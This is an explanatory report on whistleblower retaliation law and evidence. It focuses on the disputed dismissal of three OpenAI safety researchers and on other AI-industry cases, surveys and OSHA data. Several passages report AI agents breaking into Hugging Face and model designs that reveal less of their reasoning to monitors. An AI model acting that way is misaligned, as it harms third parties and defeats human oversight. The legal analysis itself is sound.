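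Federal law uses a similar test for employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously decided that such an employee need not prove "retaliatory intent", meaning hostility towards him for reporting. Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage securities and told his supervisor that UBS's traders were pressing him to slant it. Soon afterwards the supervisor, who had given him a strong review, recommended removing him from the staff. The bank dismissed him and blamed cost-cutting. A jury awarded Murray about $900,000, but an appeals court threw the award out because the judge had not told jurors to look for retaliatory intent.

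Under *Murray*, a manager who dismisses a safety researcher because she keeps emailing the launch committee has retaliated, even if he feels no hostility toward her and sincerely thinks she is in the wrong job.

In 2025 the appeals court set aside Murray's verdict again, this time because the judge had told jurors to count any factor that "tended to affect" the decision "in any way". The report must have actually contributed to the decision, not merely tended to influence such decisions.

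Employers still win under this test when they have good records. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a California appeals court rejected a county employee's section 1102.5 claim without a trial because the county had shown clearly enough that it would have dismissed her for insubordination and dishonesty anyway.

#### The 90-day presumption

Since January 2024, California's SB 497 has made the causal link easier to establish by adding a rebuttable presumption in the employee's favour when the employer acts against them within 90 days of the protected activity. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers conduct protected under section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has no such presumption, so a researcher with claims under both laws should plead both.

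"Rebuttable" means that the company can answer with evidence of another reason. The Legislature did not say how much evidence that takes, and a company will argue that a plausible reason is enough to end the presumption. Even then, the employee could still rely on the contributing-factor test.

The 90-day window is also too short for the way AI companies punish people through reviews. If the company issues ratings on 15 December, the presumption covers only reports made on or after 16 September. A researcher who raised her concern in August and received a poor rating in December would have to prove the link between the two without the presumption.

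#### Which test applies

| Claim | The part the report must have played | What the company must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 (California) | A contributing factor, with a presumption for action within 90 days | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway |
| SB 53's whistleblower chapter | A contributing factor | The same |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | A contributing factor | The same |
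| Californian public-policy claim | A substantial motivating reason | It must offer a lawful reason, and the jury chooses |
| Breach of the company's pledge | Probably the reason for the dismissal, since few courts have considered such a claim | Probably nothing, though it will offer a reason |
| UK dismissal | The main reason | Its reason for the dismissal, once she has raised some evidence of another |
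| UK detriment short of dismissal | More than a trivial influence | The ground on which it acted |
| EU directive | She shows only that she reported and suffered harm | That it had justified grounds |

A researcher protected only by the pledge is in the weakest position both to prove retaliation and to enforce the pledge. AI developers could make proof easier by adding a sentence that adopts the contributing-factor test, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published one. Oddly, British rules make retaliation easier to prove in a bad review than in a dismissal.

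### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees, who turned out to be the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

#### The concerns they had raised

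Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the text a model writes as it reasons), and Wang was a co-author. The three say that by the summer of 2026 they were warning colleagues about new model designs that could be more capable but harder to understand or control.

Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs of this kind. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent it to Greenblatt, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

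Korbak's outside contacts were part of his job. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, carry out a limited investigation. Korbak says he objected internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI named him to the team working with METR, and METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

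#### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

OpenAI's security investigators called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

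The three say that OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. These are the reasons they say they heard, with the replies:

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the sole reason |
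| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked | He had authorisation and removed sensitive details | The same |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked nearly a year earlier to lose the access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | The company had no problem with the access itself |

An at-will employer in California generally does not have to give written reasons for firing someone, whereas a British employer must give them within 14 days if a dismissed employee with two years' service asks. The British rule would have helped here, because a company finds it much harder to change its reason after putting it in writing.

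#### The public argument

OpenAI has consistently said that the three fired researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". A research executive wrote in a 7 October memo to staff, quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. The executive added that OpenAI strongly agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had sent to its board and safety committees.

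The researchers published that letter on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to let its safety staff talk openly with outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The next day OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had violated policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, KJZZ reported.

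Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns and predicted it would not, "because our firing was pretextual". Korbak says former colleagues have told them that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

#### How strong is the evidence of pretext?

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that OpenAI's reasons for dismissing three employees looked pretextual because they were weak and differed for each person, even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same moment. A court would take that seriously, along with OpenAI's later reference to further violations it did not describe. Employers who add reasons later often do so because their first ones were not good enough.

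But one leak inquiry can turn up three different breaches. OpenAI may also have kept its explanations short for ordinary reasons, since lawyers tell companies to say little in exit meetings and a full account might reveal the information it was trying to protect. Mowshowitz, a critic of the company on this subject, accepts that legal, ethical and practical reasons might prevent it from sharing a good explanation.

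Other facts help OpenAI. The inquiry followed a news report about a closely guarded design, and the company questioned people besides the three. According to the researchers' own letter, nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, so a wish to get rid of critics does not explain why the company chose these three. Korbak had also written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and glad that he was allowed to say so.

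Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI can't show what they contained, and the researchers can't show that they were harmless. If a company has a rule against unapproved channels, an auto-delete setting looks bad whatever the employee's motive, even if many people in Silicon Valley use it.

The contributing-factor test would change the argument in one important way. Suppose OpenAI honestly believed that the three had mishandled information. Under the ordinary test an honest belief would probably defeat the claim. Under section 1102.6, the researchers could ask how they came under suspicion and whether anyone would have dismissed them for the same conduct if they had not been pressing executives about monitoring. These records would go a long way towards an answer:

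- the list of everyone the investigators questioned, and why they chose each person;
- what happened to other employees who used Signal for work;
- the authorisation Balesni says he had, including whether it covered the document and the app or only the conversation;
- Wang's request to lose access to the executive's inbox, and her report of the email she opened;
- messages among the people who decided on the dismissals, especially any that mention METR's access or the monitoring proposal.

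OpenAI holds nearly all of the relevant records. Until someone outside the company sees them, the fair conclusion is that the researchers have raised a serious question about motive but have not proved retaliation, and that OpenAI has not shown the misconduct it alleges.

#### Whether OpenAI's pledge covered them

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy protects reports to public authorities. METR and Redwood are private nonprofits, so telling them about a danger is not a protected report, even if they know more about it than any regulator does.

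OpenAI's complaints also match what the policy lists as misconduct. The list includes unauthorised disclosure, alternative communication channels and, under the heading of business records, using "non-approved communication channels". An employee could therefore commit misconduct by using the wrong app to say something harmless to an outsider she had permission to contact.

Korbak's one argument from the policy's text is that OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone for "participating in an investigation", and METR was investigating at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI would reply that the phrase means its own inquiries into reports of misconduct, which is the more natural reading in context. But the policy does not define "investigation", and OpenAI had put Korbak on the team.

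The researchers' better argument relies on safety concerns they raised with colleagues and executives, not on their outside contacts. These concerns were Korbak's objection about METR's access and Balesni's monitoring proposal. OpenAI says in the policy that staff should often raise such concerns through "normal business channels", so they count even without a hotline report. If they contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI broke its pledge, regardless of what the researchers did on Signal.

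Global Security Investigations, the team that questioned the researchers, is also one of the teams to which OpenAI invites staff to report misconduct. That makes it awkward to complain about this internally, though the company's check for conflicts of interest should send a complaint about that team elsewhere.

#### Whether the law covered them

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote soon after the dismissals that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that the law probably should not protect them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, agreed that the three researchers would probably not legally qualify as whistleblowers. Both wrote before the researchers had given their side, when the only known allegation was that they had shared information with an outside group.

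For the internal concerns, the legal question is instead whether the researchers reported a breach of law or a catastrophic danger that SB 53 recognises. Stating a preference for models that are easier to monitor might not count as either. An objection that OpenAI was not following its own safety framework would be a much stronger basis for a claim. If their concerns did qualify under section 1102.5, those they raised in August would fall well within the 90-day window for the presumption of retaliation.

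On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging deficient safety procedures and misleading statements, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has. The suit isn't about the dismissals, but an employee who had complained internally about the safeguards at issue in that attack could now cite it as evidence that she reasonably believed the company was breaking the law.

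#### Congress and the new outside assessors

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reported that the letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

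The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast. If that is right, the company set aside an accurate internal warning, but this does not show that anyone punished the two employees.

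Members of the minority party cannot force a company to answer. The Democrats will control the House from January, and its committees could then demand documents that so far only OpenAI has seen.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, which weakens the researchers' fear that the company would use their dismissal to end such work. All three former employees still objected to the terms, which they see as a retreat from the employee-level access Altman promised in September. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. One of them, Apollo Research, may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The agreements don't settle why OpenAI dismissed the researchers, but they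 still leave staff without an open channel to outside experts.

### Three other disputed dismissals

#### Devin Kim and xAI

In June 2026, Devin Kim sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He had joined xAI in 2024 and quickly risen to a leadership position. Kim says he repeatedly warned that Grok, the company's chatbot, lacked proper safeguards. He says Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and his supervisor, rejected his proposals and then dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders.

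The timing is the best part of his case, and xAI's knowledge of his complaint should be easy to prove because he says he complained to the person who dismissed him. If xAI argues that he never gave the presentation, he can respond that Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against someone the employer believes "may disclose" information, as well as someone who already has.

The weaker part of his case is the first step, showing that he made a report the law protects. SB 53 was not yet in force, so he needs to have reported a violation of some other law. In his complaint, quoted in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. His lawyers probably chose those words to fit the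 statute. xAI could answer that he was predicting violations, not reporting them, and that a co-founder may replace a senior employee who disagrees with his priorities.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters when Kim filed the suit, and his account remains a set of allegations. The most useful evidence would be the date on which Ba decided to dismiss him. If Ba decided before anyone had scheduled the presentation, the timing would mean much less.

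#### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 closely resembles those of Korbak and Balesni. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, and press reports at the time said the company had dismissed him for leaking. He gave his own account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June.

He said he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and sent it to some board members after a security incident. The company gave him a formal warning for this. It later dismissed him for sharing a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers, although he said he had removed sensitive material and that asking outsiders for comments was normal at the time. He said the company told him that the memo to the board was a large part of why it dismissed him instead of warning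 him again.

If somebody at OpenAI did say that, it would be close to ideal evidence under the contributing-factor test, because it would mean the report made the punishment worse. But the only public source for the remark is Aschenbrenner, and thezvi's *OpenAI #8* presents the story as accurate "at least according to Leopold". OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and disputed his description of its security. Aschenbrenner did share a document outside the company, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether that was a real offence or an excuse.

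Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may have learned the wrong lesson from giving Aschenbrenner an explicit reason that made the company look bad. Two years later, it told three researchers very little.

#### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior policy executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress, she had warned that the feature would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough.

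According to the newspaper, the reason OpenAI gave her was sex discrimination against a male colleague, which had nothing to do with secrets. She called the allegation false, and OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. A company cannot ignore a discrimination complaint just because the person accused has criticised a product, and the colleague has rights too. But such a complaint also gives executives who want to remove a critic an easy way to do it.

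Telling these possibilities apart would require evidence that is not public, including when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether OpenAI has dismissed other executives over similar findings. If OpenAI normally responds to such findings with a warning or training, her opposition to the launch might explain the harsher penalty even if the finding was correct.

### What to do before reporting

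An employee can improve her position a good deal before she sends anything. Judging by these disputes, most of the useful preparation happens while she still has her job, her access and her manager's goodwill.

#### Choosing the channel and the words

An employee with a safety concern should send it to someone whom both the pledge and the statute recognise as a recipient. For a researcher in California, that usually means a person with authority over her, with a copy to Compliance or the formal reporting channel. A conversation over lunch may qualify under OpenAI's policy, but she would have trouble proving what she said.

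If she also needs to talk to an outside evaluator, she should first ask for written permission that covers the person, the subject, the documents and the app. Balesni says he had authorisation to speak to Greenblatt, and the company still objected to how he did it. She should then stay within the permission, even if the approved channel is slow.

The email should name the rule at stake, for example: "I believe releasing the model on Thursday would breach section 4 of our safety framework, and therefore SB 53." If she writes only "I am worried about Thursday", the company can much more easily call it a business disagreement. She should claim a breach only if she has reason to believe there would be one, and should give that reason in a sentence or two.

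#### Keeping records without breaking rules

Good records let an employee prove the timing of events and what the company knew. She should keep her offer letter, share agreements, past performance reviews and the version of the pledge in force when she reported her concern. She should also keep a dated diary of meetings and changes in her work, leaving out confidential technical details.

Copying the company's documents as evidence is risky. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing* (1995), a secretary who expected to lose her job had taken home copies of confidential financial papers as protection. The newspaper company found out only after dismissing her. The US Supreme Court held that the copying did not defeat her age discrimination claim. But it also held that she could not normally get her job back, and that her back pay should generally stop on the day the company discovered the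 copying. A researcher with $2.5 million of unvested shares could lose much of her claim in the same way. She can instead record where each document is and ask the company in writing to preserve it.

She should not use disappearing messages for anything connected with the dispute. Once she expects a legal claim, deleting messages can lead a judge to assume that they would have hurt her case.

Secretly recording a confidential conversation is generally a crime in California, so an employee who is given a reason orally should write it down immediately and email a summary to HR the same day, asking for any corrections. If Korbak had sent such an email after his exit meeting, OpenAI would have had to correct it or leave his account undisputed.

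#### Getting advice early

A lawyer is most useful to an employee before she makes the report, when she can still change its wording and recipient. She should use her own phone and account to talk to the lawyer, since messages on company systems may not stay private.

The phone inspections at OpenAI are a good reason for employees to have a lawyer they can call. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's personal messages, but makes an exception for material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Employers may use that material only for the investigation or a related proceeding. An employee can ask which messages the investigators want and request time to get legal advice, but an at-will employer may treat a refusal as failure to cooperate.

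A dismissed employee is safer having a lawyer read any exit papers before she signs them, because a general release in exchange for a few months' salary can end a claim worth far more.

#### Deadlines

Time limits vary widely, and an internal complaint or appeal does not usually pause them. The table's example is a dismissal on 1 October 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Last day in the example |
|---|---|---|
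| UK: ask a tribunal for interim relief, which can keep her pay going until the hearing | 7 days | 8 October 2026 |
| UK: begin a tribunal claim | 3 months less a day under the old rule, which Parliament has legislated to extend to 6 months | 31 December 2026 under the old rule |
| Sarbanes-Oxley: complain to the US Labor Department | 180 days | 30 March 2027 |
| California: complain to the Labor Commissioner | 1 year | 1 October 2027 |
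| California: sue for dismissal against public policy, or for breach of an implied contract | 2 years | 1 October 2028 |
| New York: sue under section 740 | 2 years | 1 October 2028 |
| California: sue under section 1102.5 | 3 years, but 1 year for the civil penalty | 1 October 2029 |

A British employee must also contact Acas, the official conciliation service, before bringing most tribunal claims, and doing so pauses the filing deadline. SB 53 sets no deadline for retaliation claims, so California's three-year limit for rights created by statute probably applies, but it isn't safe to rely on that until a court confirms it.

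Under the federal rules, the 180-day deadline usually runs from the day the company tells the employee of its decision, even if she stays on the payroll after that. An employee of a publicly traded developer who gets two months' paid notice could therefore use up a third of that time before her job ends. In California, the time for a dismissal claim generally starts when the job ends.

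## What surveys and studies show about the treatment of people who report

Roughly half of American workers who report misconduct say they suffered retaliation. The federal agency OSHA upholds about one in a hundred of the retaliation complaints it investigates. Neither figure measures how often employers retaliate. Nobody has measured that, at AI developers or anywhere else, because it would require knowing managers' real reasons for thousands of decisions. The figures can still help a researcher judge her risk if she knows what each one measures.

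### What reporters say happened to them

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American nonprofit that helps companies run ethics programmes, has surveyed workers about misconduct since 1994. Its latest American results (ECI, 2025) come from a 2023 survey of more than 2,800 employees of for-profit companies. Of these employees, 46% had observed misconduct, 64% of those had reported it, and 49% of those who reported it perceived retaliation. About 14% of all the employees surveyed therefore reported misconduct and perceived retaliation.

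The 49% figure comes from only about 800 people. If they were a random sample, the sampling error would be between three and four percentage points either way. A bigger uncertainty is what each person counted as retaliation. ECI (2021) describes the measure as "the retaliation perceived by employees after they reported misconduct", so it can include a month of cold looks as well as a dismissal.

Many of these people probably worked for companies that forbid retaliation. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to make sure staff know that retaliation for good-faith reports is banned. The survey is therefore a rough guide to how often staff believe that an employer with such a rule has broken it.

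Employees can be wrong about whether they were retaliated against. Someone who reports a colleague in May and gets a poor review in June may blame the report when the review was fair. But a researcher whose manager lowered her rating at a calibration meeting because she made a report may never suspect it. A survey of employees will also miss some of the people who suffered most, those who were dismissed and are still out of work.

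Fear also distorts the retaliation rate. Perceived retaliation was lower in 2023 than in 2020, but the share of observers who reported what they saw also fell, from 75% in 2017 to 71% in 2020 and 64% in 2023. If the people who expected punishment stopped reporting, the retaliation rate would fall even if managers behaved no better.

The figure has also changed more than employers' behaviour plausibly could. It was 44% in 2017, 79% in 2020 and 49% in 2023. The pandemic may explain part of the jump, but a measure that varies this much in six years is not precise. The rate varies just as widely between countries, from 29% in China to 74% in India in ECI's 2018 *Global Workplace Survey*. Some of that gap may be real, and some may come from differences in what workers call retaliation or are willing to admit to a stranger.

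The survey suggests that people in the United States who make reports often feel punished for it, even though most employers and many laws forbid retaliation. It is not known how often they were actually punished.

### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced what happened to the people who revealed them. Employees revealed 27 of the frauds, and ten of those employees hid their identity. Of the 17 who were named, 14 (82%) lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered.

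Many also said they had to move to another industry, and often another town, to escape harassment. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed problems at Xerox, said his client would never get another job in corporate America.

Journalists who exposed frauds did much better than employees who did. None of the journalists was demoted within a year, compared with 12% of similar journalists, and 18% were promoted, compared with 10%. Exposing a fraud counts as good work for a journalist, but an employee who exposes one has usually embarrassed the people who decide her pay.

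The alarming 82% figure is a poor estimate of the risk to the researcher with the unsent email. The sample includes only large frauds that became public, so it leaves out employees whose managers fixed the problem after a warning. It also has only 17 cases, so two different outcomes would move the percentage by about 12 points.

Cause and effect are also uncertain. Five of the 17 had brought wrongful-dismissal suits, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired them for an internal warning or whether they exposed the fraud in revenge for losing their jobs. But they also point out that people who let themselves be named should be those who expected to gain most from it, so those who stayed hidden might have fared even worse if their employers had identified them.

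Some of those employees had a financial reason to accept the risk. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Three people in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. In healthcare, where the government is a major customer, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. A researcher who reports an unsafe model normally has no such reward to offset the possible loss of her unvested shares.

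### Why "over 90% of cases" does not measure the risk of reporting internally

AIWI's guidance tells AI employees that over 90% of American retaliation cases involve people who reported inside the company, and that raising concerns internally may increase their risk. Bloomberg Law's *Government Whistleblower and Compliance Programs Share Same Goals* gives a slightly different version, in which over 90% of those who brought retaliation cases "had reported internally first".

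*Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, examines 102 reported decisions from 2010 to 2018 in cases under two federal laws, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. It includes only cases where the record made clear to whom the employee had reported. In 91% of them, the employee had reported only internally before the alleged retaliation. In 5% the employee had reported only to the government, and in 4% to both.

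Kohn and colleagues' data cannot support their conclusion that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation, because the data don't include how many people reported internally and how many externally. Posner's *Are Most Whistleblowers Just Rogue Employees Out For a Buck?* describes an ethics survey of 4,600 employees in which only 2% reported misconduct externally.

Suppose 1,000 people report misconduct, 980 of them only to their employer and 20 to the government, and employers punish 30% of each group. Of the 300 people punished, 294 (98%) would have reported only to their employer, even though both routes were equally risky.

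The same numbers are also not safe evidence for the opposite claim, that external reporters were over-represented in the court cases. Although 2% of reporters reported externally and 9% of the court cases involved someone who had, the two figures come from different groups of workers, and people who approach the government are more likely to have a lawyer who can bring a lawsuit.

Court decisions also leave out most disputes. A case that settles early or goes to arbitration usually produces no public decision, and an employee who finds a better job may never sue. AI companies' staff can often settle or arbitrate a dispute, or leave for a better job.

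Judges found illegal retaliation in 19 of the cases, and in 18 of those the employee had reported only internally. The Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty* limited Dodd-Frank's protection to people who report to the SEC, so it excluded nearly everyone in that group. Kohn, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, wants Congress to reverse the decision, and his data is a good argument for doing so.

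External reporting could still be safer for some people, because an employer cannot punish a reporter it cannot identify, and the SEC accepts anonymous reports through a lawyer. But most people try their employer first. Bloomberg Law reports that nearly 83% of the insiders who won SEC awards between 2012 and 2017 had reported internally first. The National Whistleblowers Center found the same of 89.7% of employees who later sued under the False Claims Act. Neither figure measures how often people who report face retaliation.

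### What happens to official complaints

OSHA investigates retaliation complaints under more than twenty federal laws. It has published outcomes only through fiscal year 2023, which ended that September. The table shows outcomes under all those laws for that year, and under Sarbanes-Oxley for six years because a single year has few Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

| Outcome | All laws, fiscal 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, fiscal 2018–2023 |
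|---|---|---|
| OSHA upheld the complaint | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1%) |
| The two sides settled | 868 (24%) | 156 (19%) |
| OSHA dismissed it | 2,154 (59%) | 466 (58%) |
| The employee withdrew it | 562 (15%) | 83 (10%) |
| The employee moved the case to a federal court | 42 (1%) | 89 (11%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 |

An employee is therefore far more likely to get a settlement than a finding in her favour. Settlements are ambiguous because a company may pay to end a weak claim or to keep a strong one quiet. If only the complaints OSHA upheld were true, the rate of retaliation among these complaints in 2023 would be under 1%. Counting every settled complaint as true would raise it to 24%.

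It could also be higher, since OSHA can dismiss a complaint because the law did not cover the report, whatever the manager's motive. Some of its investigations have also been poor. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program* describes an audit by the Labor Department's inspector general, which found that about 80% of investigations in the year to October 2009 missed at least one essential step. OSHA may have improved since then, but its investigators now have more work. According to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, the number of staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, and new cases per employee rose from about 22 to about 29.

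In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases. Many of the rest belonged with another agency, and OSHA has since changed its online form to redirect such complaints. Cases still pending had been open for an average of 151 days, down from 187 a year earlier. A researcher with 90 days to exercise her stock options could lose them before an investigator reached a conclusion.

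About three quarters of the cases OSHA completed in 2023 concerned workplace safety law, which has little to do with dangerous AI models. The Sarbanes-Oxley column is closer to what an employee of a publicly traded developer could expect. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also send complaints to the Labor Department, OSHA's parent agency, so the bill's value depends partly on how well the department investigates. The department plans to move all cases except those on workplace safety, along with 38 of the 114 staff, to a new Office of Civil Rights.

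### What is known about AI developers

#### Whether staff know and trust the policies

Evidence about AI staff is much thinner. AIWI, which campaigns to make developers publish their policies, says on its *AI Companies* page that a large share of the current and former insiders it interviewed did not know or understand their company's reporting system. It does not give the number of interviews or a percentage. The page also quotes two answers from an anonymous survey of insiders. One person found the procedures unclear and wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". The other expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

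The second answer fits the control managers have over ratings and assignments, but two quotations cannot show how common either view is. AIWI also reports that at least one former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. That account cannot show how common either view is either, but if it is true, the company gave its staff a good reason to skip the training.

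AIWI is trying to collect better evidence through a survey open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. The core version takes five minutes and asks about awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels people would use. AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026 and had published no results.

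The survey's results will need careful interpretation even if many people respond. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's survey, and AIWI campaigns for stronger protection. AIWI also has to keep impostors out while letting people answer anonymously, which it does partly by asking questions that only an insider could answer. It promises on the survey page that it collects no metadata, but also says there that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to spot false responses. The two statements may be compatible, but the employees with the most to fear will notice the apparent contradiction.

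Outsiders often depend on what companies say about their own whistleblowing policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records developers' answers to a questionnaire, which don't show whether staff believe the policies. OpenAI pointed to its public policy, while xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private. Anthropic published its policy a month later. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, chose not to answer, which let it skip the rest of the whistleblowing questions.

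A company could survey all its employees at little cost, asking whether they know where to report a safety concern, whether they think anyone would act on it, and whether they would expect to be punished for reporting it. An outside firm would have to run the survey, because employees might not answer candidly if their employer could see their responses.

#### Open dissent without punishment

There is evidence that AI companies tolerate a good deal of criticism. In July 2026, over a thousand staff at AI developers signed a letter of dissent, and nearly 400 OpenAI employees backed an industry-wide slowdown. The companies do not appear to have punished anyone for signing. Two years earlier, the four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter all did so anonymously.

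International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which draws on Axios reporting, describes researchers who publicly criticise their employers and push executives towards stronger safety measures. In one example of their influence, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans for a further $25 million of political spending. The article attributes this influence to the pay and terms available to researchers. Companies have offered the most sought-after researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and some have favourable vesting terms and considerable freedom to speak publicly.

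An executive would hesitate to punish such a person, since a competitor would hire her the same week. Junior engineers and contractors have much less of this protection, and they probably make up more of the people who see problems first. Speaking up in a large group is also safer, because a company can hardly dismiss 400 people and nobody has to be the one who spoke up. The researcher's email is different because she sent it alone and accused her own managers of breaking a rule.

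The absence of visible punishment is also weaker evidence against retaliation than it seems. If managers had quietly given 20 of a thousand signatories smaller refresh grants because of the letter, perhaps none of the 20 would know why.

#### The October dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is the main evidence on the other side. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, contrasts the dismissals with Sam Altman's remark, made less than three weeks earlier, that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. They argue that OpenAI has policed its safety staff but not its own behaviour. Koch runs AIWI, and the three wrote the article days after the dismissals to make a case.

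The claim that the dismissals have frightened other staff comes mostly from the three researchers. It is believable, because staff can't see the evidence behind the dismissals and a cautious person would assume the worst. But the three are in a dispute with OpenAI, and unhappy colleagues are the most likely to have contacted them.

Nobody has published a count that would test it. OpenAI could compare how many safety concerns its staff raised, and what share were anonymous, in the three months before and the three months after 1 October. If named reports fell by half and anonymous ones doubled, that would be strong evidence of fear. However, the Hugging Face attack gave staff unusually many reasons to raise concerns over the summer, which complicates the comparison. AIWI could make a similar comparison if its survey drew enough responses both before and after that date.

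Besides the sixteen anonymous cases, AIWI has documented six named cases of AI insiders who raised concerns, including the harm each person suffered as a result. These histories are useful to someone deciding what to do. They cannot show how often raising a concern leads to such harm, because nobody knows how many insiders raised one, got a sensible answer and went back to work.

### Figures a company could publish

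A developer already holds most of the data that outsiders would need to track retaliation. The simplest figures are the number of safety concerns raised, the number of retaliation complaints and the number of complaints the company upheld. If staff raised 200 concerns in a year and 12 people complained of retaliation, the rate would be six complaints per 100 concerns, which outsiders could follow from year to year and compare between companies.

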